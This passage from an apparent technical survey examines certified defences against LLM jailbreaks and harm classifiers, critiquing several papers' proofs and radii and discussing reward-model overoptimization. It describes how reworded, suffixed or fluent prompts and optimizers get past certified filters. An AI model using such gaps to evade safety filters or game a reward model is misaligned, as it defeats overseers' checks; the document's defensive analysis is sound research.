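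The proof does not fully match this procedure, so the radii are better taken as estimates than as guarantees. The radius applies to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text and might change which words survive the shortening. The main theorem is about all the copies, while the algorithm counts votes only in the largest group. Most seriously, the proof assumes, as the masking bound does, that a word has no effect on the copy once it is replaced. But the procedure picks each synonym to match the original word, so an attacker who changes that word changes the synonym too.

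Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. They hide a random part of the user's prompt, leave the system's own instructions intact and fine-tune Llama-3-8B to recognize harmful requests from what remains. Their headline result is an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens with 70% of the tokens kept. Write ρ for the probability that all the replaced tokens are hidden. The theorem says that the vote is safe if the winner's lead exceeds 1 − 2ρ, but the proof printed below it arrives at 2(1 − ρ), which is the masking bound again with a threshold of 0.5. The difference is enormous:

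| Tokens kept | Median radius reported | Largest radius the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

(MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.) Even the theorem as stated could not give 14.6, because with 70% of the tokens kept and 100,000 copies, a unanimous vote would certify at most 7. The reported radii are wrong, but the fine-tuning may still be useful, since a model that recognizes harm from fragments has a higher pA.

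The last of these methods, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, addresses the problem that language models answer SmoothLLM's garbled prompts badly. It alters characters or words at random in copies of the prompt, rewrites each copy in normal language, for instance by paraphrasing or summarizing it, and then takes the vote. On a test of whether models follow instructions precisely, GPT-3.5 scored 63.2% without a defence, 44.0% with SmoothLLM and 61.2% with the best version of the new method.

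Its guarantee is a statement about voting. With N copies, the model refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if the probability of refusing a single copy is at least

1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For ten copies and ε = 5%, the bound is 0.89. The paper calls it tight, but an exact calculation shows that 0.70 is enough. Using either threshold requires knowing how often the model refuses copies of the attacked prompt. The theorem does not derive this rate from the model's behaviour on the original request, so it gives no radius around that request within which the guarantee holds.

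| Method | What it certifies | Assumption | How far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM (Robey and colleagues) | The model's harmless response | The attack fails once k suffix characters change | Only attacks that fit the assumption | N responses per prompt, and much worse instruction-following |
| Probabilistic certificate (Kumarappan and Mehrotra) | The model's harmless response | After k changes, each suffix succeeds with probability at most ε, and the attacker doesn't adapt | Only attacks that fit the assumption, such as k = 6 and ε = 5% | About 10 responses per prompt, plus attack tests to estimate k and ε |
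| CluCERT (Wang and colleagues) | A classifier's label for an ordinary task | Synonyms leave no trace of the original words, and the attacker can't exploit the shortening or grouping | 1.16 to 3.51 words on average, as reported | 1,000 altered copies per input |
| Noise-augmented alignment (Cheng and colleagues) | The model's refusal | The user's text is the only part the attacker can change | Reported as 14.6 tokens on average with 70% kept, but 0 by the proof | Fine-tuning and 100,000 copies per certificate |
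| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | The model's refusal | The model refuses a single altered copy at least 89% of the time (for N = 10 and ε = 5%) | The attacked prompt itself, with no radius | 7.7 seconds per prompt instead of 0.7 |

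## Verifying regions of a classifier's internal activations

Certificates based on the number of edited tokens are limited because that number is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. "How do I build a bomb" and "Instructions for making explosives" mean much the same but share no words. However, a classifier converts each prompt into a list of numbers before it picks a label, and prompts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. Some researchers therefore define "harmful" as a region in the space of these numbers and try to prove that the classifier labels every point in it harmful.

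Kezins and colleagues verify regions of activations in the last hidden layer of three harm classifiers. They chose that layer partly because only one simple calculation remains between it and the label, and software can check that calculation exactly. Bounds that start from the tokens are usually too loose to be useful by the time they reach the label.

### The worst corner of a box

The last hidden layer summarizes the whole prompt in one vector x, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 768 in the standard versions of BERT and GPT-2. The classification head is the final step that turns this vector into a score:

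raw score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. A sigmoid function then converts the raw score into a harm score between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a higher raw score always gives a higher harm score.

The simplest region is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each number in x. The raw score is lowest at the corner where each number is at its lower limit if its weight is positive and at its upper limit if its weight is negative. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the score is above the threshold everywhere in the box. The check needs one multiplication per number, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the layer.

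Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the bias is 0 and the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a raw score of 0. The worst corner of the box [1, 2] × [0, 3] is (1, 3), where the raw score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the harm score is 0.27, so the box fails. The worst corner of its lower half, [1, 2] × [0, 1.5], is (1, 1.5), where the raw score is 0.5 and the harm score is 0.62, so the lower half passes.

Suppose the larger box came from three harmful prompts, with activations A = (1, 0), B = (2, 3) and C = (1.5, 1). Their raw scores are 2, 1 and 2, so the classifier labels all three correctly. The box fails only because of a corner that is far from all three activations. The half of the box that passes does not contain B.

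Rotating the box can solve this. A box aligned with the line from A to B still contains all three prompts, and its lowest raw score is 1. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) used rotated boxes for sentences in *ANTONIO*. Kezins and colleagues adopt this method, aligning the box with the main directions in which the activations vary. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every raw score unchanged, so the check remains exact.

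### Boxes and mixtures fitted to 10,000 prompts

Kezins and colleagues trained the three classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset of safe and unsafe exchanges with chatbots. To define the harmful regions, they ran 10,000 harmful examples from another dataset, ToxiGen, through each classifier and recorded the activations. ToxiGen consists of machine-generated text about social groups, so "harmful" here means toxic. They drew a single box around all 10,000 activations, then tried several smaller boxes around clusters.

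They also fitted Gaussian mixtures, which describe the activations as one or more overlapping clouds. Each cloud has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how far they vary together. The raw score is a weighted sum, so within each cloud it follows a normal distribution with

mean = w·μ + b

variance = wᵀΣw

Coverage is the share of the mixture above the threshold. A coverage of 90% means the classifier would catch nine in ten harmful activations drawn at random from the fitted mixture. This is a weaker claim than a box certificate, which covers every point in the box.

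The table shows the results at two thresholds. The standard threshold best balances catching harmful prompts against passing safe ones, on a test set with 100 of each. The strict threshold is the lowest score of any harmful prompt in that test set, so the classifier catches all 100.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Single box | fails | fails | fails |
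| Several boxes | fail | fail | fail |
| Mixture coverage | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Strict threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Single box | fails | fails | fails |
| Several boxes | fail | fail | fail |
| Mixture coverage | 100% | 98% | 80% |

At the strict threshold, BERT's coverage rises from 55% to 100%, but its precision (the share of blocked prompts that are harmful) falls from 93% to 63%. Of the 100 safe prompts in the test set, BERT blocks 59 instead of 6, and GPT-2 blocks 83 instead of 25. Llama blocks 3 at both thresholds because they are the same.

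### Why every box failed

Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes" and that they proved this without constructing any adversarial prompts. But a box can fail for two reasons, only one of which is a fault in the classifier.

A box always fails verification if it contains a prompt that the classifier already gets wrong. If the example had a fourth harmful prompt, D = (1, 2.5), its raw score would be −0.5, and every region containing D would fail, whatever its shape. Kezins and colleagues looked for such prompts among 10,000 known harmful examples and found them. The lowest harm scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below even the strict thresholds. The two examples they print are lists of openly offensive remarks about women and about Chinese people, so these are real classification errors.

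Kezins and colleagues take this as confirmation that the failures are not just a side effect of oversized boxes. It does confirm that the classifiers make mistakes. However, the single box had to contain all 10,000 examples, so it was certain to fail if any of them scored below the threshold, and running the classifier on the examples is enough to find that out. The result for several boxes is less clear, since the clustering method can leave outliers out of every cluster. They give one verdict per set of boxes and do not report how many boxes in each set failed.

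A box can also fail because of a region that contains no activations, like the corner at (1, 3). This problem gets much worse with more dimensions, because the worst corner combines the most unfavourable value in every direction. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent directions with equal weights, and the activations extend four standard deviations either side of the average in each. The worst corner has a raw score 256 standard deviations below the average. Practically any classifier would fail on such a box, even one that labelled all 10,000 examples correctly.

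A tighter region would not make the test more informative. The tightest convex region around a set of points is their convex hull. The raw score is linear, so its lowest value over the hull occurs at one of the original points. The hull therefore passes if the classifier labels every example correctly and fails if it gets one wrong, which makes verifying the hull equivalent to testing the examples one by one. A box can fail when the hull passes, but only because it includes points outside the hull.

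### How well the regions describe harm

The boxes also describe harmful prompts poorly in Llama, the largest model. Kezins and colleagues drew each box around 9,900 of the harmful examples and counted how many of the other 100 it contained. Llama's single box contained only 23% of them. Splitting it into clusters raised this to 28% at best and lowered precision from 89% to about 64%. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the new harmful examples, but its precision was 56% because it also contained many safe ones.

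Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's 23% to the way it spreads harmful prompts over a large part of the activation space. The number of dimensions could explain much of that figure. In any fixed direction, a new example has a 2 in 9,901 chance of lying beyond all 9,900 earlier ones. If the directions were independent, a new example would stay within the limits in all 768 of GPT-2's directions 86% of the time, which is close to GPT-2's actual result, but in all 4,096 of Llama's only 44% of the time. Aligning the box with the earlier examples would lower both percentages, because the alignment fits those examples better than new ones.

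Mixtures have no hard edges and can include more of the new harmful examples. With the right settings, Llama's mixture included up to 97% of them, counting an example as included if the mixture's density there was above its 5th percentile. The coverage figures are harder to interpret. BERT's mixture has a single component, so its distribution of raw scores is a normal curve with the mean and variance of the 10,000 measured scores. The 55% coverage figure is an estimate of the share of harmful examples BERT catches, which could be counted directly from those scores. BERT caught 86 of the 100 test examples at the same threshold. A direct count would help show whether the normal curve fits badly or the test examples were unusually easy.

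Llama's 80% coverage is also unreliable because Kezins and colleagues calculated it with a covariance matrix that ignores how the numbers vary together. A full matrix for 4,096 numbers needs far more examples than were available. Ignoring covariance can change the calculated coverage considerably. In the two-number example, suppose harmful activations have a mean of (1.5, 1.5), variances of 0.25 and 1, and a covariance of 0.4. The raw score then has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.4, and coverage is 99%. Without the covariance, the variance becomes 2 and coverage drops to 86%. With other weights, ignoring the covariance could overstate coverage instead. Llama caught all 100 harmful examples in the test set, so its true coverage may well be higher than 80%.

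GPT-2 ranks first under the mixtures at the standard threshold, although it was clearly the worst of the three at distinguishing harmful from safe test prompts. Coverage is calculated only from harmful activations, so a classifier can score highly by blocking too much.

### What a check of the head leaves out

The proof covers points in the last hidden layer, but not how the transformer maps text to those points. Suppose a box passes, and the activation for the plain request "How do I build a bomb" falls inside it. An attacker who appends a nonsense suffix changes the activation, possibly by a large amount. If the new activation lies outside the box, the filter may let the prompt through even though the proof is still valid. Ruling this out would require a proof that the activation for every version of the request within a threat model stays inside the box, which brings back the problem of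 bounding the whole transformer. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer remains unverified.

The same gap makes failures hard to use. A failing corner in the last hidden layer is a list of numbers, unlike a camera image that violates a requirement. Nobody can convert it back into a prompt, and there may be no prompt that produces it.

The regions also cover only the kinds of harm in the examples. Kezins and colleagues mention that they have no regions, and so no guarantees, for weapons of mass destruction, privacy violations or self-harm.

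Verification of activation regions can include the earlier layers. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines a region by a pattern of active and inactive neurons that is typical of a class. The verifier then checks that inputs which produce the pattern get the right label. On handwritten digits, the patterns covered 84% of the data and still let the verifier check a significant part of the input space. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work and argues that the usual small neighbourhoods around individual inputs cover only a tiny part of the space. Both approaches need verifiers that can handle the whole network, and such verifiers are a long way off for large language models.

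### Sentences inside verified regions

A region that passes verification is useful only if real sentences fall inside it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured whether they do with the *ANTONIO* tool. They call the underlying problem the embedding gap. Every sentence has an embedding, the vector that represents it, but most vectors correspond to no sentence. A small neighbourhood around an embedded sentence may therefore contain no other sentence, whereas every point in a small neighbourhood around an image is also an image.

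The study used two classifiers that could serve as filters in front of a chatbot. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question some laws require chatbots to answer truthfully. The other detects medical questions. Each is a small two-layer network whose input is a sentence embedding reduced to 30 numbers.

Casadio and colleagues drew a region around each training sentence from the class to be detected. The region was either a cube of fixed size or a rotated box that contained the sentence and several variants of it, with misspellings, changed words or new phrasing. They then used ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, to try to prove that the classifier gave the correct label throughout each region. To see whether the regions were useful, they generated further variants of the training sentences and counted how many fell inside any region, verified or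 not.

| Task | Region around each sentence | Regions verified | Further variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine or human | Cube, 0.005 either side | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| | Cube, 0.05 either side | 0% | 38.47% |
| | Box around variants with changed words | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical question | Cube, 0.005 either side | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| | Cube, 0.05 either side | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| | Box around rewritten variants | 50.09% | 28.74% |

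The small cubes had an excellent verification rate, but on the medical task they contained just 10 of 11,209 further variants. The larger cubes contained many more, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about them. On the first task, boxes fitted to variants had a higher verification rate than cubes of similar size and contained more variants. On the medical task, their verification rate was much higher and they contained about as many variants.

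Better software and training raised the verification rates. Marabou, a complete verifier, certified 11.69% of the changed-word boxes on the first task and 61.57% of the rewritten-variant boxes on the second. Adversarial training inside such boxes raised these rates to 45.12% and 82.24%. On the medical task, another leading verifier reached 88.41%. These results are much more encouraging than those of Kezins and colleagues, but the problem is also easier because the boxes are small, each surrounds one sentence and its variants, and they have 30 dimensions instead of hundreds or thousands. The method also supplied safeNLP, a benchmark for the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

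In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues mixed all three kinds of variant and counted only sentences inside verified boxes. With their best classifiers, they verified 21.89% of boxes on the first task and 73.47% on the second, and those boxes contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the variants. The two percentages for each task are nearly equal, as expected if the counted sentences were also used to draw the boxes. The study describes both sets of sentences in the same way, so these figures are probably weak evidence about new sentences. Even the further variants in the table are altered versions of training sentences, and a question phrased in a completely new way may fall outside every box.

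A verified box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. This happened in 3 of the 3,400 boxes on the first task. One of these sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", and the classifier provably treats it as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. Casadio and colleagues found no such sentences on the medical task. The problem may come partly from the variants that define the boxes. When a language model rewrote sentences for the first task, two human annotators judged that the original label still applied in only 78% and 70% of cases, although they often disagreed about which ones.

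Casadio and colleagues reduce the danger by verifying only the class that the filter must catch. A safe sentence that falls into one of those boxes is then refused unnecessarily. If they had also verified boxes of "safe" sentences, they would have proved that the filter lets through any harmful sentence that falls into one.

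## Why a certified answer can be wrong

The verifier's proof about "You a chump" was valid, but the classifier's label for that sentence was wrong. This can happen because the proof only compares the classifier's labels with each other, not with the correct labels.

### From a stable label to a correct one

Write T(x) for the true label of an input x. A certificate of radius r at x establishes that

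F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within r of x.

A specification needs something else:

for every reachable input z, if F(z) = "safe", then T(z) = "safe".

The true label T doesn't appear in the certificate, so the certificate can't imply the specification without further premises. These three are enough:

- **Coverage.** Every reachable input z lies within r of some reference input x that has a certificate of radius r.
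- **Correct reference labels.** F(x) = T(x) at each of those reference inputs.
- **Constant truth.** T(x′) = T(x) for every x′ within r of a reference input x.

Coverage supplies a reference input x for any reachable z, and then

F(z) = F(x) = T(x) = T(z)

The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives every reachable input the same label as the reference input. If that label is correct, and the true label is the same for every reachable input, then the classifier is right about all of them, including those it labels safe.

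The classifier misses a pedestrian in image 5 of the invented table of camera images, which violates the second premise. If the pedestrian is visible in every image in the certified ball around image 5, the certificate proves that the classifier misses the pedestrian in all of them.

People can check the reference labels by hand because there are only finitely many reference inputs. The assumption that the true label stays the same throughout a certified ball is easy to accept for faint changes to pixels, but it often fails for words, as when "shed" replaces "bomb". Coverage requires every input the optimizer can reach to lie in a certified ball. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that proofs at selected points do not establish robustness at all points. No certified ball contains a point on the boundary between two labels, so coverage can hold only if the optimizer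 can't reach that boundary.

A safety filter can rely on a weaker guarantee because the specification tolerates false positives, such as blocking the bomb shelter question. Every reachable harmful input only has to lie in a certified ball around some input that the classifier labels harmful. Erase-and-check works this way for short suffixes. Someone must still show that every reachable harmful prompt has such an input nearby, and a reworded request may not have one.

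A robustness proof in exact arithmetic may not hold for the running program. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) explains that rounding can shift a network's output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. It proposes a stricter check that allows for rounding. The check reduced certified accuracy only slightly on all the tested models except those for CIFAR-10.

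Mangal and colleagues prove a version of the derivation for averages. They draw unaltered inputs from a fixed distribution, let an attacker change each one by at most ε, and assume the true label stays constant within ε of every unaltered input. Accuracy under attack is then at least the certified accuracy on the unaltered inputs, because the three equalities apply to each input the classifier labels correctly and certifies. If certified accuracy is 64%, no such attacker can reduce accuracy below 64%.

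The 64% is an estimate from a test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a 99% confidence margin of 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 test images and 15 points for 100. The theorem also guarantees nothing for the other 36% of inputs, and an optimizer that can choose its starting point may well start from one of them.

### How often certified labels are wrong

Researchers usually describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues object that it bounds the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, whichever label is correct. If an attacker has already altered the input, the different label may be the right one, and the certificate then bounds the distance to a correct classification. The usual description fits academic tests, where the researchers know the true label,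 but an operator with a new input does not know it.

Certified accuracy counts only the certified inputs with correct labels, so it doesn't show how common these errors are. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also reports the share of ImageNet images that receive a certificate, whether or not the label is correct. Subtracting certified accuracy from this share gives the share of images with a certified error. All these results use randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 and l2 radii, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

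| Base classifier | Radius | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 20% |
| | 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 17% |
| | 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 13% |
| | 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 10% |
| Transformer behind a denoiser | 0.25 | 79.0% | 55.2% | 30% |
| | 0.50 | 68.4% | 51.6% | 25% |
| | 0.75 | 59.8% | 48.2% | 19% |

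The transformer certifies more images than ResNet-50 at every shared radius, but a larger share of its certificates are for wrong labels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so some of these errors are probably confusions between similar dog breeds, and a classifier with two labels might do much better. On a text task with four news topics, about 5% of the certificates for one token edit were for wrong labels. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) calls the share of certificates with a correct answer "conditional certified accuracy". On its task of predicting an angle, where answers within 10 degrees count as correct, this share was near 100% for every method. The share depends on the task, and measuring it requires labelled data.

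A larger radius is some evidence that a label is correct. For ResNet-50, the error rate among certified images halves as the radius rises from 0.14 to 0.75, and on the news task it falls below 1% at five edits. Cullen and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certified radii, since they often lie close to a boundary, but call this a heuristic without theoretical support. The link between radius and correctness is also a pattern in ordinary test data, and an optimizer could search for the exceptions. Cullen and colleagues report that researchers have produced certificates for manipulated inputs and have used certificates to guide manipulation. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

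### A constant classifier with certificates everywhere

Cullen and colleagues illustrate their point with a classifier that ignores its input. Applied to the driving case, it would answer "clear" with probability 0.75 and "pedestrian" with probability 0.25 for every image, whatever the camera sees. The smoothing theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved covers random base classifiers as well as deterministic ones, so it applies here. With σ = 0.5,

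R = (0.5/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25) ) = 0.25 × (0.674 + 0.674) ≈ 0.34

The smoothed classifier labels every image "clear", so it never detects a pedestrian. Each label has a certified radius of about 0.34, or 0.33 after allowing for sampling error with 100,000 copies. These certificates are valid, and they even understate the classifier's stability, since no change of any size would alter the label.

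An operator who looks only at certified accuracy might miss the problem. On the ten invented camera images, five of which show a pedestrian, this classifier would have a certified accuracy of 50% at radius 0.25, compared with 60% for the classifier in the table. If only 2 images in 100 showed a pedestrian, as could happen on a quiet road, its certified accuracy would be 98%. The operator would have to look at the false-negative rate, which is 100%.

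This classifier also satisfies the coverage premise, because every possible image lies in a certified ball. For continuous inputs, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can do this. Larger radii don't help either. The certified radius grows without limit as the probability of "clear" approaches 1, and Cohen and colleagues note that the probability can be exactly 1 only if the base classifier gives the same label almost everywhere. A developer who trained for large radii and ignored the true labels would therefore reward classifiers whose output doesn't depend on the input.

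Cullen and colleagues concede that the example may seem obvious, and nobody would knowingly install such a detector. A more realistic detector might work well in general but give a stable "clear" whenever a pedestrian wears a dark coat, just as the constant classifier would.

### Certificates for new inputs at run time

Developers mostly compute certificates on a test set before deployment. A system can also compute one for each new input, use the classifier's label if the certificate reaches radius r, and otherwise abstain. Nobody knows the true label at that point, so the certificate's value is less clear.

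Suppose an attacker changed an original input o by at most r to produce x. Then o lies within r of x, so a certificate of radius r at x proves that F(o) = F(x), and the attacker has not changed the label. Mangal and colleagues state a theorem to this effect, that an input that passes the check is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues state a theorem that sounds like the opposite, that one cannot tell from a certificate alone whether anyone has attacked the input.

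Both papers are right because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker changes the input by at most r, and they call an input adversarial only if its label differs from the original's. Cullen and colleagues don't assume a limit on the change, although they agree that the label stays constant if there is one.

Suppose a new camera image gets the label "clear" with a certified radius of 0.7. If an attacker can change images by at most 0.5, the original image also had the label "clear", but the classifier may have missed a pedestrian in both images. If the attacker can make a change of size 2, the original may have had the label "pedestrian". A harmful prompt written from scratch has no original. If a prompt filter passes it with a certificate, the certificate only proves that the filter would pass similar prompts too.

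Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that, for text, a run-time certificate has to cover the reverse of the attacker's edit. If an attacker inserts tokens, the original prompt is a shortened version of the one the classifier receives, so the certificate must cover deletions, not just further insertions.

Smoothing is also slow, needing about 2,000 passes per image in experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues. They replace most of these passes with a confidence threshold tuned on a few hundred unlabelled examples. At radius 0.14, their method uses 50 passes to choose the label and one to decide whether to accept it. It accepts 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing.

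In exchange, the guarantee is only that, on average, the system accepts at most 5% of future inputs with a label that an attacker has changed. As with the calibration in *RRISE*, the guarantee no longer holds if an optimizer picks the starting inputs. It also counts only changed labels. At radius 0.14, the system accepted 7.6% of images with a wrong label, more than the 5% limit, because most of those errors would have occurred without an attacker.

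Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. This seems to overstate what a missing certificate shows, because practical methods often fail to certify inputs whose labels are stable. Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check guarantees nothing and that attackers can provoke failures to make a system less useful. An operator could still send uncertified inputs to a person for review, but with ResNet-50 at radius 0.5, that would be 45% of all images.

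### Robustness as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues' 2023 defence of certification already contains the natural reply to Cullen and colleagues' 2025 critique. It presents robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters, and does not claim that it is sufficient.

Suppose the true label is constant throughout a ball, and the classifier gives two inputs in the ball different labels. At least one of those labels must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. A classifier that is correct throughout the ball must therefore be stable there. This makes stability a useful test for a learned specification, because software can look for violations without the true labels.

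Mangal and colleagues also connect robustness to what they call conceptual soundness, which means that a model relies on features people would accept as reasons for the label. In their thought experiment, an image classifier labels a cat "dog" because the picture contains a tennis ball. They argue that a network whose label changes with invisible noise must be relying on something just as irrelevant. This is a good argument against unstable classifiers, but it doesn't show that stable ones rely on relevant features. Faint noise doesn't remove a tennis ball from a picture, so a classifier that relies on tennis balls could have large certified radii and still mislabel the cat.

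Their other main argument is that certificates end the cycle in which attackers break a defence and developers patch it, because a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. This advantage is real, but it is limited to attacks within the threat model. The rewritten and disguised requests that got past erase-and-check were outside it.

Cullen and colleagues accept that even a partial improvement helps security, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other protections. This is plausible, though they offer no evidence about how operators behave.

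Mangal and colleagues expect certification methods for small changes to extend to other kinds of change, such as rotations, where researchers can certify a range of angles. But they doubt that anyone can formally define similarity of meaning in general, and they reject using a second network to judge it, because an attacker could fool both networks at once. The same objection applies to a classifier used as a safety specification, since it too is a network that judges something nobody can define formally. A certificate makes that network harder to fool with small changes, but doesn't show that its original judgements were right.

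## What an optimizer can reach outside the certified regions

The coverage premise requires every reachable input to lie in a certified ball around some reference input. Certified balls may be enough against someone who can only retouch a given photograph, but an optimizer that composes its own inputs need not stay near any reference input.

### Given inputs and composed inputs

In the standard threat model, an attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that few real security problems look like this. They distinguish five kinds of attack by what the attacker may submit:

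- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker gets an input and must change it in a way no human can notice.
- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker gets an input and may change it visibly if the content survives. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because viewers will put up with it.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person.
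- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that does a particular job, such as malware that still runs.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything.

Certificates for small pixel changes suit the first kind. A user trying to get past a prompt filter belongs to the fourth kind, since they can use any wording that gets the harmful answer. A language model trained on a harm classifier's score is close to the fifth kind, because it isn't given a response to alter and its responses need to look natural only if the score rewards that.

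Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker fixes a procedure before the defender trains the classifier, the defender can collect the procedure's outputs and train on them. An optimizer moves second, and its outputs depend on the classifier it is optimizing against, so data collected beforehand doesn't represent them.

### Counting the certified balls

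The smoothing example for the street scene had a certified l2 radius of 1.16. Brightening a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level changes each of its 150,528 values by 1/255, which moves the image by

√150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.52

and takes it out of the ball. Nobody could see the difference. The classifier would almost certainly give the brighter image the same label, but the certificate doesn't prove that it would.

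Suppose a developer wanted to cover every possible 32 by 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, with balls of radius 0.5. The images fill a cube with d = 3,072 dimensions and sides of length 1, so its volume is 1. A ball of radius r has volume

π^(d/2) × r^d / (d/2)!

which is about 10^−4390 here. Covering the cube would therefore take at least about 10^4390 balls, even if none of them overlapped. Each ball is far from empty, with something like 10^3000 distinct images in it, but the cube is larger still.

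Covering every possible input with certified balls is difficult because the input space has many dimensions. If a specification depended on only three sensor readings between 0 and 1, 729 balls of radius 0.1 would cover every combination, and an engineer could check each centre by hand.

For a text classifier with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an erase-and-check certificate for 20-token suffixes covers 32,000^20 strings, or about 10^90. But they all begin with the original prompt, so none is a rewording of the request.

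### Natural inputs

Nearly all of those 10^4390 balls would contain only static, which a camera in normal use does not produce. One could object that a developer needs to cover only the minute part of the cube that natural images fill.

Considering only natural images helps less than it seems to. Suppose natural 32 by 32 images varied in just 30 independent ways, and each could move an image by an l2 distance of 5, about as far as brightening it by 23 grey levels. Covering this set would still take more than 10^34 balls of radius 0.5. The figure of 30 is invented and probably too low, given how many ways the light, the street and the people in it can vary.

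The objection also depends on the optimizer staying among natural inputs. That is fairly plausible for a driving network, which can influence its camera images only by moving the car. It is false for gradient ascent on pixels, which can set the pixels to any allowed values. In text, an attacker can use natural inputs that the certificate doesn't cover. The fluent prompts that Pratap and colleagues tested had no removable part, so erase depth made no difference.

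### How far policies move

For a language model under optimization, researchers measure the distance travelled with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π for the optimized policy and π₀ for the reference policy it started from:

KL = average, over responses y from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Best-of-n selection has a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when n = 1,000. The true value can be much lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example where it never exceeds 0.69 nats for any n. The formula is nearly exact for language models because they spread their probability over a vast number of responses.

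Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality along the way. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges and labelled data for smaller reward models. Policies then optimized against the smaller models. The large model's score, which counts as the truth in this set-up, first rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the true score:

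best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. More preference data reduced overoptimization. A larger policy gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

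Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from the reference policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained policies well past 200 nats. Beyond about that distance, policies from the first round of training had negative true scores. At 200 nats, a typical response is around 10^87 times likelier than under the reference policy, which is an average factor of 2.7 per token for a 200-token response. The policy had only 410 million parameters and another model simulated the human labels, so 200 nats shouldn't be taken as a threshold for current chatbots.

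A large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL more than best-of-n does for the same amount of optimization, and they note that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either score. They therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimizers.

### Limits on best-of-n selection

The simplest remedy is to optimize less, and for best-of-n we can state exactly how much this helps. An "error" here is a harmful response that the classifier approves, and p is the probability that the reference policy produces one.

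Rank the reference policy's possible responses by score, and let u be the share that score below a given response. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by n × u^(n−1), a formula from *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). Since u is at most 1, no response becomes more than n times likelier. So

probability of an error after selection ≤ n × p

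If the classifier misjudges a sampled response with probability 1 in 100,000, choosing the best of 16 responses selects a misjudged one with probability at most 16 in 100,000. This bound holds even if misjudged responses always get the top score, and it doesn't depend on a robustness certificate.

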